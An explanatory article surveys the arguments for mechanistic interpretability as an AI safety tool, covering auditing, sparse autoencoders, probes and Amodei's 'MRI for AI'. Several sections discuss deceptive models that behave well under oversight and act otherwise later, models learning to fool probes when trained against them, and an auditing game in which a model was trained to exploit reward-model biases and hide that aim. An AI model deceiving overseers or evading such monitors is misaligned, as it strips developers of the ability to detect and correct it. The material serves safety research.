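# Theories of impact for mechanistic interpretability

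## What mechanistic interpretability is, and the first lists of reasons for it (2019 to 2022)

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer trained neural networks. Researchers study the numbers inside a network to work out what procedure it carries out. The 2024 review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* describes the aim as a complete specification of the network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode, and names AI safety as a strong motive.

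Language models are hard to understand because a training algorithm, not a programmer, determines how they work. It adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs score well on some measure. Engineers can look up any weight, or any intermediate value (activation) that the model computes for a given input, and still not know what it represents.

Researchers hope to find meaningful parts inside a neural network. A feature is a property or concept that the network represents internally, usually as a direction in the space of its activations. A circuit is a group of connected features that together carry out a step of computation. For instance, some image networks detect left-facing and right-facing dogs separately, then combine the two. A network can also store more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. This makes the parts harder to find because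 a single neuron responds to unrelated things. A linear probe is a cruder tool that doesn't involve finding circuits. It is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect one property. It computes *w·h + b*, where *h* is the activation vector and *w* and *b* are a learned vector and constant, and classifies the property as present when the result is above zero.

A theory of impact describes the steps by which a line of research, here interpretability, would reduce the risks of advanced AI. The safety worry behind interpretability is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Researchers want to look inside models because a deceptive model could have such aims and still behave well under testing.

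### Olah's four benefits

Chris Olah, who led the Clarity team at OpenAI in 2019, gave an early set of such accounts. Evan Hubinger (2019) wrote them up in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* after much discussion with Olah, but warned that the post was his own interpretation. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the breadth of human ability.) Olah named four benefits, in order of importance.

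The first reason was auditing, which gives developers a "mulligan", the golfer's term for a second shot without penalty. Before releasing a model, they use every tool they have to see what it learned. If it learned a dangerous substitute for the intended goal, they discard it and train another. Olah's team measured its progress with an "auditing game", in which one researcher tampers with a network, say by making it classify any image with both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A colleague must then find the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's errors. Hubinger added that the mulligan works as long as the AI is not actively trying to deceive the tools, a condition that matters later.

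The next reason concerned how models are designed. Machine learning researchers mostly try things and keep what scores well on benchmarks. If they understood why their models worked, they could design them deliberately and foresee failures. Olah also expected attitudes to change. Someone who has only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not know what there is to worry about in a bigger bridge, but someone who has seen a structural analysis will notice when one is missing.

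The other two benefits were more speculative. One was feedback on process, in which developers could reward a model for how it reached an answer as well as for the answer itself. Olah and his coauthors had already warned that a model trained to look right in the interface might end up fooling the interface's users. The other was "microscope AI", in which developers would train a model to predict data, never let it act, and extract what it had learned so that people could act on the knowledge themselves. Olah agreed that AI agents would probably outcompete microscopes, and he put most of his hopes on the other routes.

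All four assume that very strong interpretability is possible, which Olah knew many safety researchers did not believe. He pictured something like reverse compilation, turning a network into code that people could understand, even if it was as long as the Linux kernel. He also guessed that models get easier to interpret as they improve, because weak models have muddled concepts. He thought this trend would hold until about human level, at which point concepts would stay crisp but become alien. The evidence Hubinger cites for that guess is that one image classifier, InceptionV1, is more interpretable than an older one, AlexNet, which is little support for a trend that extends to AGI.

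### Nanda's list of 19 arguments

Neel Nanda, then at Anthropic, published *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* on 11 March 2022. It combined several of Olah's arguments with others in circulation, for a total of 19 by Nanda's count. Nanda had not thought hard about the categories and said some overlapped. The grouping below is based on when understanding would help.

| Where understanding helps | Arguments, with Nanda's numbers |
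|---|---|
| Research and forecasting | Faster alignment research (1); better prediction of future systems (2); evidence for or against feared failures (6); forecasts of sudden jumps (17) |
| Checking a model | A full audit before release (3); an audit for deception only (4) |
| Shaping training | Better human feedback (7); checks at each step of a recursive training scheme (8); a tool inside the training objective (9); intervening in or halting a training run, and favouring models whose behaviour has a short explanation (18, 19) |
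| Trust and rules between actors | Cooperation between developers (5); norms of due diligence (10); regulation (11) |
| Research culture | A field that understands its failures (12); a field that notices its own ignorance (13); the hunch that understanding black boxes must help somehow (14) |
| Replacing or supervising AI systems | Microscope AI (15); trustworthy AIs that interpret stronger ones (16) |

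The case for interpretability as a "force-multiplier" on other alignment research (1) is the least demanding. Suppose a model gives a misaligned answer. The answer alone shows researchers only that something went wrong. If they can trace the computation behind it, they can distinguish between possible explanations, choose a suitable fix, and check whether it removed the cause. Partial understanding is enough for this, provided it tells them something that simpler experiments would not. The related argument about evidence (6) is that a real, documented case of a model that seems aligned but is secretly deceptive would persuade more people to work on the problem, and could make a slowdown easier to agree on.

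Nanda distinguished a full audit from an audit for deception (4), which has a lower standard of proof. A full audit has to give developers confidence that a model is safe, which means ruling out every serious fault. An audit for deception has to find only one kind of fault, and Nanda thought it might plausibly be enough to look at random parts of a model and identify the features and circuits there. Nanda regarded this as the fallback if interpretability turns out to be harder than hoped. If the search covers only a small part of a large network, finding no deceptive circuit is weak evidence that none exists, though finding one would be strong evidence of deception.

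One of the training arguments is for intervening early (18). A half-trained model may already have bad aims but lack the skill to hide them, so they are easier to detect at that stage than at the end of training. Stopping a bad run early also saves compute, which the developer can use for more attempts. Informed oversight (8) applies the same idea to schemes in which each generation of AI helps to train the next. A check at every generation would keep a fault from passing to later ones.

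The arguments from norms and regulation (10, 11) depend on the tools becoming easy to use. Once inspecting a model's internals is routine, releasing a model without doing so starts to seem negligent, and regulators can require a check that companies are able to perform. Of the cultural arguments (12 to 14), the first two restate Olah's bridge argument, and in the third Nanda half-seriously asks whether anyone needs a theory of impact for understanding black boxes. The argument for supervising AI with AI (16) is that interpreting an advanced system may take more labour than people can supply, and that aligned AIs near human level could supply it. This assumes that someone has already managed to align those AIs.

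A small discussion group scored the arguments out of ten. Help for alignment research (1) ranked highest, followed by auditing for deception (4), full auditing (3), evidence about threat models (6) and informed oversight (8). Regulation (11) and cooperation between developers (5) ranked last. Microscope AI, Olah's favourite long shot, ranked seventeenth. Nanda called the scores "very off-the-cuff hot takes" that nobody should take seriously or expect participants to stand by. They are weak evidence, but they do reflect one real disagreement. Full auditing was the most controversial of the highly rated arguments because the group split over whether interpretability should be used at the end of training or as part of it.

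### Auditing a finished model, or training against the tool

Nanda favoured using interpretability tools at the end of training. During ordinary training a model gets no feedback on how it represents its thoughts internally, so even a very sophisticated deceiver, undetectable from its outputs, might be easy to catch by examining its internals. Nanda compared this to having one's mind read by advanced aliens. Even a person who knew it was happening would not know how to hide deceptive thoughts from the aliens' instruments. If the tool is part of the training objective, however, the model does get feedback on what the tool measures, and Nanda expected that pressure to break the tool.

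Others in the group had the opposite intuition on both counts. They thought a model that knew about the scan might find it fairly easy to avoid deceptive thoughts during it, for example by following habits of thought that lead to bad actions without any scheming. One commenter on the post reversed the analogy, suggesting that a powerful AI facing human tools is more like an adult whose mind is being read by five-year-olds. These group members also thought that using the tool in training could prevent a deceptive model from ever forming, because a model would have to become an unsophisticated deceiver before it became one sophisticated enough to game the tool.

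Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, also preferred training. He argued in a comment on the post that there is no good account of how auditing would prevent a disaster. If the audit finds the model safe, the model would have been safe without it. If the audit finds the model lethal, the developer holds it back, but another developer who lacks the tools, or doesn't take the care to use them, builds and releases a similar one.

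An audit could still help by convincing everyone else of the danger, which would give people more time. For that to work, people must have been uncertain about the risk beforehand, the tools must find evidence that convinces most of them, and the extra time must change the outcome. If, to use invented numbers, the first condition has a probability of 0.5, the second 0.4 given the first, and the third 0.3 given the other two, the probability that all three hold is 0.06. Both plans assume that deception would otherwise arise. Beyond that, using the tool in training requires only that the tool remove the deception. With these numbers, training is the better plan if the tool succeeds more than 6 percent of the time.

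Shah added that counting conditions settles nothing without their probabilities, and that a developer could do both, with one tool in the training loop and a circuit-level audit afterwards. Charlie Steiner pointed out that a second attempt is not independent of the first, since a team that does not understand why its first model failed will probably fail again. This objection applies directly to Olah's mulligan. Another reader answered that a laboratory with a comfortable lead would have time to learn from a failed audit, and that rivals might take notice if one training method kept producing unsafe models. In March 2023 Shah amended the comment to say that it undersold auditing, because if others know that a developer audits deeply, they worry less that it will release something risky and have less reason to race it. Shah had no strong opinion on how large such effects would be.

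That amendment strengthens the case for audits but doesn't address whether training against an interpretability tool makes the tool unreliable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist about alignment, expressed Nanda's fear in 2022, as quoted in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Such training rewards aligned thoughts, but it equally rewards unaligned thoughts that the detector misses. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) describes this as a case of Goodhart's law, by which a monitor that becomes a training target may stop being reliable. By then, training against interpretability tools had been nicknamed "the most forbidden technique".

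Nanda came to think the taboo was premature. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Nanda argued that all training optimises some proxy for good behaviour, and that whether internals are a worse proxy than outputs is an empirical question. Nanda took seriously the objection that developers should keep interpretability out of training, as a test set, so that they can use it for an independent check at the end. The biggest worry was probes that developers retrain regularly, say every hundred steps. A new probe can probably still read a model that evades one frozen probe, but a model trained against a regularly retrained probe might lose any representation that a probe could read.

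In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a group in Zurich and Tübingen ran something close to that test. They fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, using probes for harmfulness or dishonesty as the only alignment signal and a second penalty to keep the models from drifting too far on ordinary tasks. With frozen harmfulness probes, the probe penalty fell to zero while the models kept complying with harmful requests, as Nanda had feared in 2022. When the researchers kept updating the probes, the models' behaviour changed. On a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, one model's honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe.

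Surprisingly, after training with updated probes, a fresh linear probe separated honest from dishonest text almost as well as before. It scored 0.98 to 0.99, against 0.99 originally, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For harmfulness, the scores were 0.85 to 0.90, against 0.88 and 0.89 originally. So the retraining that worried Nanda most did not stop later probes from detecting these properties here, and it was also the version that worked. The harmfulness results were less clear than the honesty ones, because the models hardly ever refused outright and often changed the subject or produced broken text. The results are a counterexample to the prediction that training against a tool must destroy it, but the models were small and a linear probe could read both properties from the start. A far more capable model with something to hide is a harder case, and the paper leaves stronger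 optimisation as an open question.

### Segerie's critique and the replies

The most sustained attack on the whole list was Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). Segerie, who later co-founded the French Center for AI Safety, went through Nanda's arguments one by one (counting 20, with the auditing of a training run as a separate entry) and argued that, for many of them, another method would reach the goal more directly. For example, Segerie recommended governance work for getting developers to cooperate, and talking to a chatbot, as the people who test such models already did, for finding out how it misbehaves.

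Nanda had offered induction heads, circuits that let a language model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in a text, as a sign that interpretability could reveal sudden gains in ability during training. Segerie replied that researchers had found the jump in ability by ordinary measurement, through the model's error rate and its success at copying random strings. Interpretability only showed afterward that the jump coincided with the new circuits, so it helped explain the jump but did not predict it.

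On deception, Segerie drew on Hubinger's eight levels of interpretability, only the top two of which offered any way to deal with deceptive models. Segerie estimated that the field had reached the second level. Hubinger had also warned that even better tools might miss a deceptive model, because it may not be thinking about deception when someone examines it, just as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle. The model may behave well whenever an overseer is present and act deceptively later, when it gets the chance. Segerie was also critical of enumerative safety, the hope of checking a complete list of a model's features, and warned that interpretability research might do harm by speeding up AI progress or giving developers a false sense of control. The research was also absorbing talent. At one training programme in June 2023, 14 of the 16 research projects were on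 interpretability.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied to Segerie's post by objecting to its method of argument. Ngo wrote that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and that new science shouldn't be judged by whether it has a worked-out path to benefit. Ngo thought interpretability was the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning and worth pursuing for that reason alone, but agreed that too many junior people were probably working on it. Segerie answered that this defence would justify any research programme at all. Segerie has a point, since Ngo's argument supports funding basic science but gives no further reason to expect any particular entry on Nanda's list to come true.

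Shah's defence was more practical and treated interpretability as a bet on new "affordances", things researchers would become able to do and could then build into other safety methods. For example, two AIs debating in front of a human judge might be able to criticise each other's internal reasoning as well as their stated arguments. Shah also liked to try the tools on real tasks, such as fixing a fault in a model, mainly because a researcher who has misunderstood the model will fail at the task, and less because the tools would beat other methods right away. Shah also pointed out that Segerie's objections about dual use, and about training models to trick the tools, apply to any technique for building aligned models, so if they count against interpretability, they also count against nearly all technical alignment work.

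Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research group, took a position closer to Segerie's, at least on bottom-up work that builds from neurons and circuits. Greenblatt thought such work would be useful only if it succeeded very ambitiously, to the point where researchers could explain almost any randomly chosen part of a model very well. Greenblatt roughly estimated that a full explanation of a trillion-parameter model would take at least 200,000 pages. Existing explanations did badly even on parts researchers had picked because they looked easy.

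In a later review of the post, Segerie judged the fears about speeding up AI progress to be probably wrong, said it was a little too strong to call auditing deception "out of reach", and admitted to having undervalued plain scientific understanding. But Segerie kept the central complaint, and still could not name a mechanistic technique that beat older methods at a practical goal on anything but a toy problem.

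Looking back on the list, Nanda said that it had taken one to three hours to write and that some of its arguments mattered much more than others. Nanda also said the critique had not changed the main point, since Nanda largely agreed with Ngo and Shah. The list was only meant to show that interpretability could help in many ways, and Nanda thought it wiser to keep several of these in mind than to reason backwards from "a specific and fragile theory of change". By 2025, Nanda's view of how much researchers could hope to understand had shifted.

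## Listing every feature of a model as a route to safety guarantees (2022 to 2025)

The most demanding theory of impact is enumerative safety, the hope of using a complete list of a model's features to show that the model will never do certain things. Anthropic researchers proposed this in a 2022 paper on toy models of superposition. In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), Chris Olah called it a "north star" for the company's interpretability research.

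One of the earliest written uses of the phrase "enumerative safety" seems to be in Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's August 2023 critique, which credits it to Neel Nanda. Olah's essay from May 2023 does not use the phrase. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues used it in September 2023 in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* and cited the 2022 paper.

### From samples to a complete list

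Developers would like to be able to say that a model will never lie to people or manipulate them. Let X be the set of all possible inputs, and let B(x) mean that the model does the forbidden thing on input x. The claim is then

∀x ∈ X: ¬B(x)

or, in words, "for every input x, the model does not do the forbidden thing". Testing establishes this only for the inputs that someone tries. If a model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10^4,699 possible inputs of 1,000 tokens, so testers can only ever sample them. As Olah pointed out, machine learning normally deals with average performance over a known distribution of inputs, while the safety worry is about the worst case on unfamiliar ones.

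The number of features in a model, on the other hand, is finite. Researchers could in principle go through all of them, even if there are billions. To get from such a list to a claim about all inputs, the argument needs five premises:

1. Everything the model computes consists of features and the circuits that connect them.
2. The list F = {f₁, …, f_N} contains all of the features.
3. Each feature has the meaning that researchers gave it on every input, including inputs they never looked at.
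4. Forbidden behaviour always involves some identifiable set D of features or circuits. In symbols, B(x) implies that some member of D is active on x.
5. Researchers can show from the model's weights that no input activates any member of D.

If all five are true, B(x) is impossible for every x. If any one is false, the guarantee is lost.

The premise that danger can be identified from a model's features met objections early. A model that can follow a spy novel has to represent deception, so finding a deception feature proves little. The 2022 paper acknowledged this in a footnote and suggested a subtler claim, that the deception features play no part in certain circuits. Segerie doubted that either version would work. A feature that responds to guns could belong to a dangerous system or to one that is good at spotting guns. Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances,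 probably draws on ordinary features such as the date and the user's needs, and removing those would make the model less useful. Segerie also argued that a system can deceive people through its interactions with the world even if no single part of it is dangerous. Studying circuits instead of features addresses the gun example, because a circuit shows what the model does with the information, but it does not address deception that arises only from interactions with the outside world.

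### Olah's case for starting with small parts

Someone worried about lying could skip the full list and search the model for lying directly. Olah thought this was too easy to get wrong and gave an example from image classifiers. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, reliably develop a detector for dog heads. The layers just before it detect snouts, fur and eyes, but not yet the head as a whole. A linear probe trained to find dog heads in one of those earlier layers will still be accurate, because a weighted sum of snout, fur and eyes predicts a dog head very well. The researcher will then wrongly conclude that the layer has a dog head detector. A probe for lying could mislead in the same way.

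If a circuit is small enough, researchers can determine mathematically whether a claim about its behaviour is true. But such claims cover very little of what a model does. Olah compared circuits to assembly instructions, which programmers rarely write but can consult when they need to check how a program works.

A complete list of a large language model's features would probably have many millions of entries, and it might be useless without some way to organise it. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) had already warned that even if contractors interpreted every neuron in a model like GPT-3, people still wouldn't understand the model as a whole.

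Olah hoped to find that organisation inside the networks. Features often form families, such as the same shape at different angles, and researchers who understand one member largely understand the rest. In image models, recognising such symmetries had simplified some circuits by as much as 50 times. Language models appeared to have families too, including neurons that respond to a particular token in a particular language. There were also signs of larger structures. In image networks with separate branches, similar neurons gather in the same branch, a little like regions of a brain, and a small experiment found a comparable layout in a network without branches. Olah also hoped that different models learn the same features, a property called universality, so that work on one model would apply to others. Most of the evidence came from image models. Olah thought language models had similar structure,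 obscured by superposition.

The other way to scale up was to have AI systems do the interpreting. Olah thought there was a significant chance that this would be very important, since AI was improving exponentially and interpretability might only keep up by using it. But developers would then need a reason to trust the AI doing the auditing. Olah expected that there were ways around this problem, but that many of them would make interpretability fail in the same situations as other safety methods, which would make it much less useful as an audit. Olah preferred human analysis where possible, or a compromise in which AI speeds up the work and people verify the important parts.

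Olah called the plan "vague, highly speculative" and said that it had a significant chance of not working.

### Sparse autoencoders

One way to get a complete list is to build models whose neurons correspond to features. Elhage and colleagues tried this by changing a function inside the model so that strongly active neurons suppress weakly active ones. The share of neurons for which a person could quickly find an explanation rose from 35 to 60 percent, though the gain was smaller in the largest models. On its own, the change made a model perform like one 30 to 50 percent smaller. An extra normalisation step restored the performance, but apparently by letting the model keep other features spread across many neurons at activations too small to notice. The team warned that anyone who looked only at the interpretable neurons could wrongly believe they understood all the features. This is particularly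 bad for enumerative safety because an incomplete list would look complete.

The alternative is to leave the model as it is and extract the features afterwards. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on two small language models using these equations:

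c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc = Σᵢ cᵢfᵢ

Here x is a vector of the model's activations and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. Each row fᵢ of the matrix M is the direction of one feature, and cᵢ is how active that feature is. The vector b is a learned constant, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. M has more rows than x has entries, so the dictionary can hold more features than the activation space has dimensions. Training minimises

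L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature activations, multiplied by a constant α, and it pushes most of them to zero. With a higher α, fewer features are active at once but the reconstruction is less accurate.

Training does not reward features for being meaningful, so Cunningham and colleagues tested for that separately. They had a language model read passages on which a feature was active, describe the feature, and use the description to predict its activity on other passages. The feature's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. On average, SAE features scored well above neurons and the directions found by standard statistical methods, but the advantage shrank in later layers and almost vanished in the last one. Many individual scores were low. The first five features in one layer scored between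 −0.11 and 0.57, and the highest-scoring one responded to the number 5 but also, more weakly, to personal names.

They also tested whether the features affected the model's behaviour. In one task, the model had to complete sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to" after a sentence that named two people. The researchers needed to edit fewer SAE features than components from a standard statistical method to change the answer. This is better evidence than the description scores. Other researchers later found that SAEs trained on networks with random weights get similar description scores, so a good score doesn't prove that a feature plays a part in anything the model has learned.

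In October 2023, Anthropic published its own results in *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*. Researchers had split a layer of 512 neurons in a small model into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. According to *Towards Monosemanticity*, a post about the same work, the features were largely the same across different models, which supported Olah's hope for universality. Anthropic concluded that the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models was engineering rather than science.

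In May 2024 the company applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, its medium-sized commercial model at the time, using dictionaries of up to 34 million features. Some features related to deception, flattery and security flaws in code. Another represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified that feature strongly, the model described itself as the bridge.

### How much of a model the lists cover

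These results showed that SAEs could find meaningful features in a large model, but enumerative safety requires finding all of them. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the number found in Claude 3 Sonnet at over 30 million, and guessed that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. By those figures, the list covered at most about 3 percent. The true share was probably lower, because about 65 percent of the features in the largest dictionary never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens. Excluding those leaves about 12 million features, or 1.2 percent of a billion.

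A claim about all of a model's features fails if the list omits a single one that matters. Even a list that covered 99.9 percent of a billion features would leave a million unexamined, and a dangerous one could be among them. Features that a model rarely uses are the hardest to find, and they might include some of those behind a rare but catastrophic action.

Anthropic also found that the set of features it had extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet was incomplete. The model could name every London borough when asked, but researchers found features for only about 60 percent of them. In July 2024 Olah compared SAEs to telescopes, with larger ones revealing more and fainter stars. Some features might be so rare that no affordable SAE would find them, and he likened these to dark matter.

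The total number of features may not be a meaningful quantity. *Towards Monosemanticity* described the size of the dictionary as a "knob" that sets how finely researchers see the model. In *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong* (2024), a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, writing in a personal capacity, explained why this is a problem for listing every feature. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes separately, using six features. An SAE with too large a dictionary could learn nine features, one for each combination, such as "red circle". The list would be longer but would describe the model less well. At the extreme, an SAE could learn a separate feature for every piece of data.

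The same essay questioned whether everything in a model is a feature. Counting the missing boroughs as missing features assumes that a model can know something only by having a direction for it. A chess program may follow the rule for how knights move without any part of it representing that rule, because the knowledge is spread over many circuits and rules of thumb. Some features could also have no meaning outside the computation, like a loop counter in computer code, and researchers who label features by looking at the text that activates them would have trouble interpreting these. Both points count against the premises that features make up the whole computation and that each one has a fixed meaning people can identify. The essay's author, who worked on SAEs, thought they could be useful even if both points were true.

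SAEs also leave part of the activations unexplained. The reconstruction x̂ never exactly equals the activation x, so checking every feature in x̂ leaves the remainder, x − x̂, unchecked. Anthropic's SAEs explained at least 65 percent of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations, which leaves up to 35 percent outside the list of features. OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. Replacing GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions lowered performance to about that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute, so the missing part included some information that GPT-4 was using.

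Finally, a list of features does not show what the model does with them. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studied one difficulty, which is that features in superposition share neurons, so the weights appear to connect some features that have no real role in each other's computation. Anthropic's researchers had avoided this problem by tracing how a model produces its output on one specific example. But an explanation of one example does not cover all the others, so this approach has the same limits as testing. Olah and colleagues had come to see these spurious connections as a central issue for reasoning about a model more broadly.

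### Comparing SAEs with simpler methods

An incomplete list could still be useful if SAE features were better than other tools at finding known dangers. DeepMind's interpretability team tested this in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025). The team compared how well ordinary linear probes and probes restricted to a limited number of SAE features detected harmful intent in users' prompts. The test included kinds of prompts that were not in the training data, such as jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training).

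The ordinary probes were nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 SAE features did fit it and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but they did clearly worse than ordinary probes on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of this gap. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse on unfamiliar prompts than probes trained on the original activations. This suggests that the SAE had lost some of the information about harmful intent, which matters more for enumerative safety than how the probes compare. Because of these results, the team cut back its work on SAEs.

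Other comparisons gave similar results. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, simple methods beat SAEs at steering language models. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* concluded that SAE-like tools had generally not outperformed simpler methods in practical work such as lie detection. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's ordinary neurons give as sparse a description as SAE features do, although avoiding neurons was much of the reason for using SAEs.

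Probes are limited too, because someone has to decide what to look for and collect examples of it. SAEs avoid this requirement, and *I Am the Golden Gate Bridge*, a commentary on Anthropic's 2024 results, notes that researchers train an SAE once per model and can then search it with little effort for anything, including things they did not expect. In the same study, SAE features helped the DeepMind team spot misleading patterns in its own training data.

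*SAFER* (2025) used SAEs in a similar way on a reward model, which scores answers so that developers can train a chatbot to give better ones. The researchers compared pairs of answers in which people had preferred one for safety reasons, and picked out the features whose activity differed most between the two. GPT-4o rated how relevant each feature was to safety, and the researchers kept only those with the top score. They could then use these features, without needing a complete list, to choose which training examples to corrupt or remove, and so change how the reward model handled safety.

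## Amodei's case for an "MRI for AI" (2025)

In April 2025, a month after DeepMind's team cut back its work on SAEs, Amodei published *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He was optimistic about the field, but his plan did not depend on a complete list of features. He wanted a checkup that would catch most of what can go wrong with a model, and he wanted it before AI systems became too powerful to run without one.

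### Risks that come from opacity

Amodei argued that several risks arise because nobody can see why a model does what it does. The most serious was deception, which ordinary testing can miss. Researchers had made models lie in somewhat artificial experiments, but nobody had caught one scheming for power in ordinary use. Amodei thought this lack of evidence might explain why people disagreed sharply about the danger.

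Amodei similarly argued that developers discover jailbreaks only by trying prompts, whereas a clear view of a model's internals might let them block all jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge the model has. Opacity also keeps AI out of some work. Companies avoid using models where a few unpredictable errors could do great harm, and lenders can't use them for mortgage decisions where the law requires an explanation.

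These problems require very different amounts of understanding. A lender explaining one mortgage decision has to trace only one output, while a developer trying to block every jailbreak has to know something about all possible prompts, which is as demanding as enumerative safety. The checkup that Amodei went on to describe falls in between, since it might find weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit but would not rule out every jailbreak.

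### Scanning, treating and scanning again

Amodei compared the checkup to the MRI scans a patient has before and after treatment. Researchers examine a model's internals for a wide range of problems, such as a tendency to lie or to seek power. If they find one, the developer treats it with further training, and the researchers scan the model again to see whether the treatment worked. Amodei expected such scans to become a key part of how Anthropic tests its most capable models before release. The treatment step is an addition to Olah's version of auditing, in which the developer threw a bad model away and trained another.

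One difficulty is that a developer who keeps treating a model until it passes the scan is indirectly training it to pass. In a footnote, Amodei argued for keeping interpretability as a test set, an idea Nanda later took seriously. He recommended that developers be very hesitant to train production models directly on features or circuits. He also warned, without giving a specific limit, against using the scan too many times in one training run, because each use leaks a little information about the test into the training.

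### The race, and three ways to gain time

Amodei wrote that he "would bet strongly in favor of" interpretability, on its current trajectory, becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years (by 2030–2035). Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. But Amodei thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, so he concluded that interpretability was in a race with model intelligence.

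On those dates, interpretability could easily lose the race. The 5-to-10-year range starts three years after 2027, so either Anthropic would have to beat its chief executive's forecast or its 2027 goal was less ambitious than what he forecast. Amodei thought partial progress would still help, because each advance lets researchers diagnose more problems.

He asked for three things to improve the odds:

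- **More research.** Amodei urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability, and invited academics, especially neuroscientists, to join the field. This would speed up interpretability without slowing AI. He added that Anthropic would try to gain a commercial advantage from it, and that competitors who disliked the idea should invest too.
- **Disclosure rules.** Governments would require companies to publish their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before release. Amodei opposed requiring the scans themselves, because the method was so undeveloped that it was unclear what a law should ask for. Disclosure would help indirectly, by letting companies learn from each other and showing which were more responsible.
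- **Export controls on chips to China.** If democracies had a lead of one or two years, they could "spend" part of it on interpretability before building the most powerful systems. Without a lead, Amodei expected competition to make any slowdown impossible.

Of these, only export controls would directly create extra time, and only if companies then chose to slow down. In another footnote, Amodei was "quite skeptical" that they would, even in democratic countries, because so much money was at stake. He thought truly compelling evidence of danger might make a slowdown just barely possible, and that interpretability was the most likely source of such evidence. The plan is therefore partly circular, because interpretability needs time to mature but may have to produce its most dramatic findings early to gain that time.

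### What a clean scan would mean

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) had set out a more ambitious hope. It called mechanistic interpretability a "big, risky bet" that might eventually allow something like a "code review" of a model, which would either identify unsafe aspects or "provide strong guarantees of safety". Amodei's scan would have "a high probability of identifying a wide range of issues". This is a weaker goal and easier to meet, but the scan would be useful only to someone who knew roughly how often it failed.

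Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 out of 1,000 models have a serious hidden fault. The scan misses 20 percent of the faulty models and raises a false alarm on 10 percent of the sound ones. It therefore passes 20 faulty models and 810 sound ones. Of the 830 models with a clean scan, 2.4 percent are faulty, compared with 10 percent before the scan. In general, if *p* is the share of models that are faulty, *m* the share of faults that the scan misses and *a* the share of sound models that set off a false alarm, then

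P(faulty | clean scan) = *pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*))

The table shows what happens when one of the three numbers changes.

| Faulty models (*p*) | Missed faults (*m*) | False alarms (*a*) | Faulty among clean scans | Faulty among alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 10% | 2.4% | 47% |
| 50% | 20% | 10% | 18% | 89% |
| 10% | 60% | 10% | 6.9% | 31% |
| 10% | 20% | 50% | 4.3% | 15% |

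The same scanner gives much less reassurance if half of all models are faulty, and nobody knows the true share. In the last row, about 85 percent of alarms are false, and a developer under pressure to release a model might start ignoring them.

Amodei warned against scanning too often because repeated scans make it more likely that a faulty model will pass one. If further training never removes the fault and each scan independently has a 20 percent chance of missing it, a developer who keeps retraining and rescanning has a 67 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting a clean result within five scans.

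### Testing the scanner on planted faults

Doctors can estimate error rates like these because a biopsy or operation often confirms later who was ill, and they have many patients to compare. A tumour also can't learn what the scanner detects. Interpretability researchers had very few confirmed cases of models that developed hidden bad aims naturally, so they planted faults in models and tried to find them.

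Amodei's main evidence that scans could work was an experiment of this kind, which Samuel Marks and colleagues described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). It was a version of the auditing game that Olah's team had played with image networks. A red team trained a language model to seek high scores from reward models, including by exploiting their known biases, and not to reveal this objective. Several blue teams, who did not know the objective, then investigated the model using behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data.

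Amodei reported that multiple blue teams succeeded and that some of them made productive use of interpretability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, adds a detail he left out, that success relied heavily on access to samples of the training data and the team without that access failed. Searching training data is a legitimate way to audit a model, but it doesn't scan the model's internals. The game had too few teams to show how much interpretability helped or whether the successful teams needed it.

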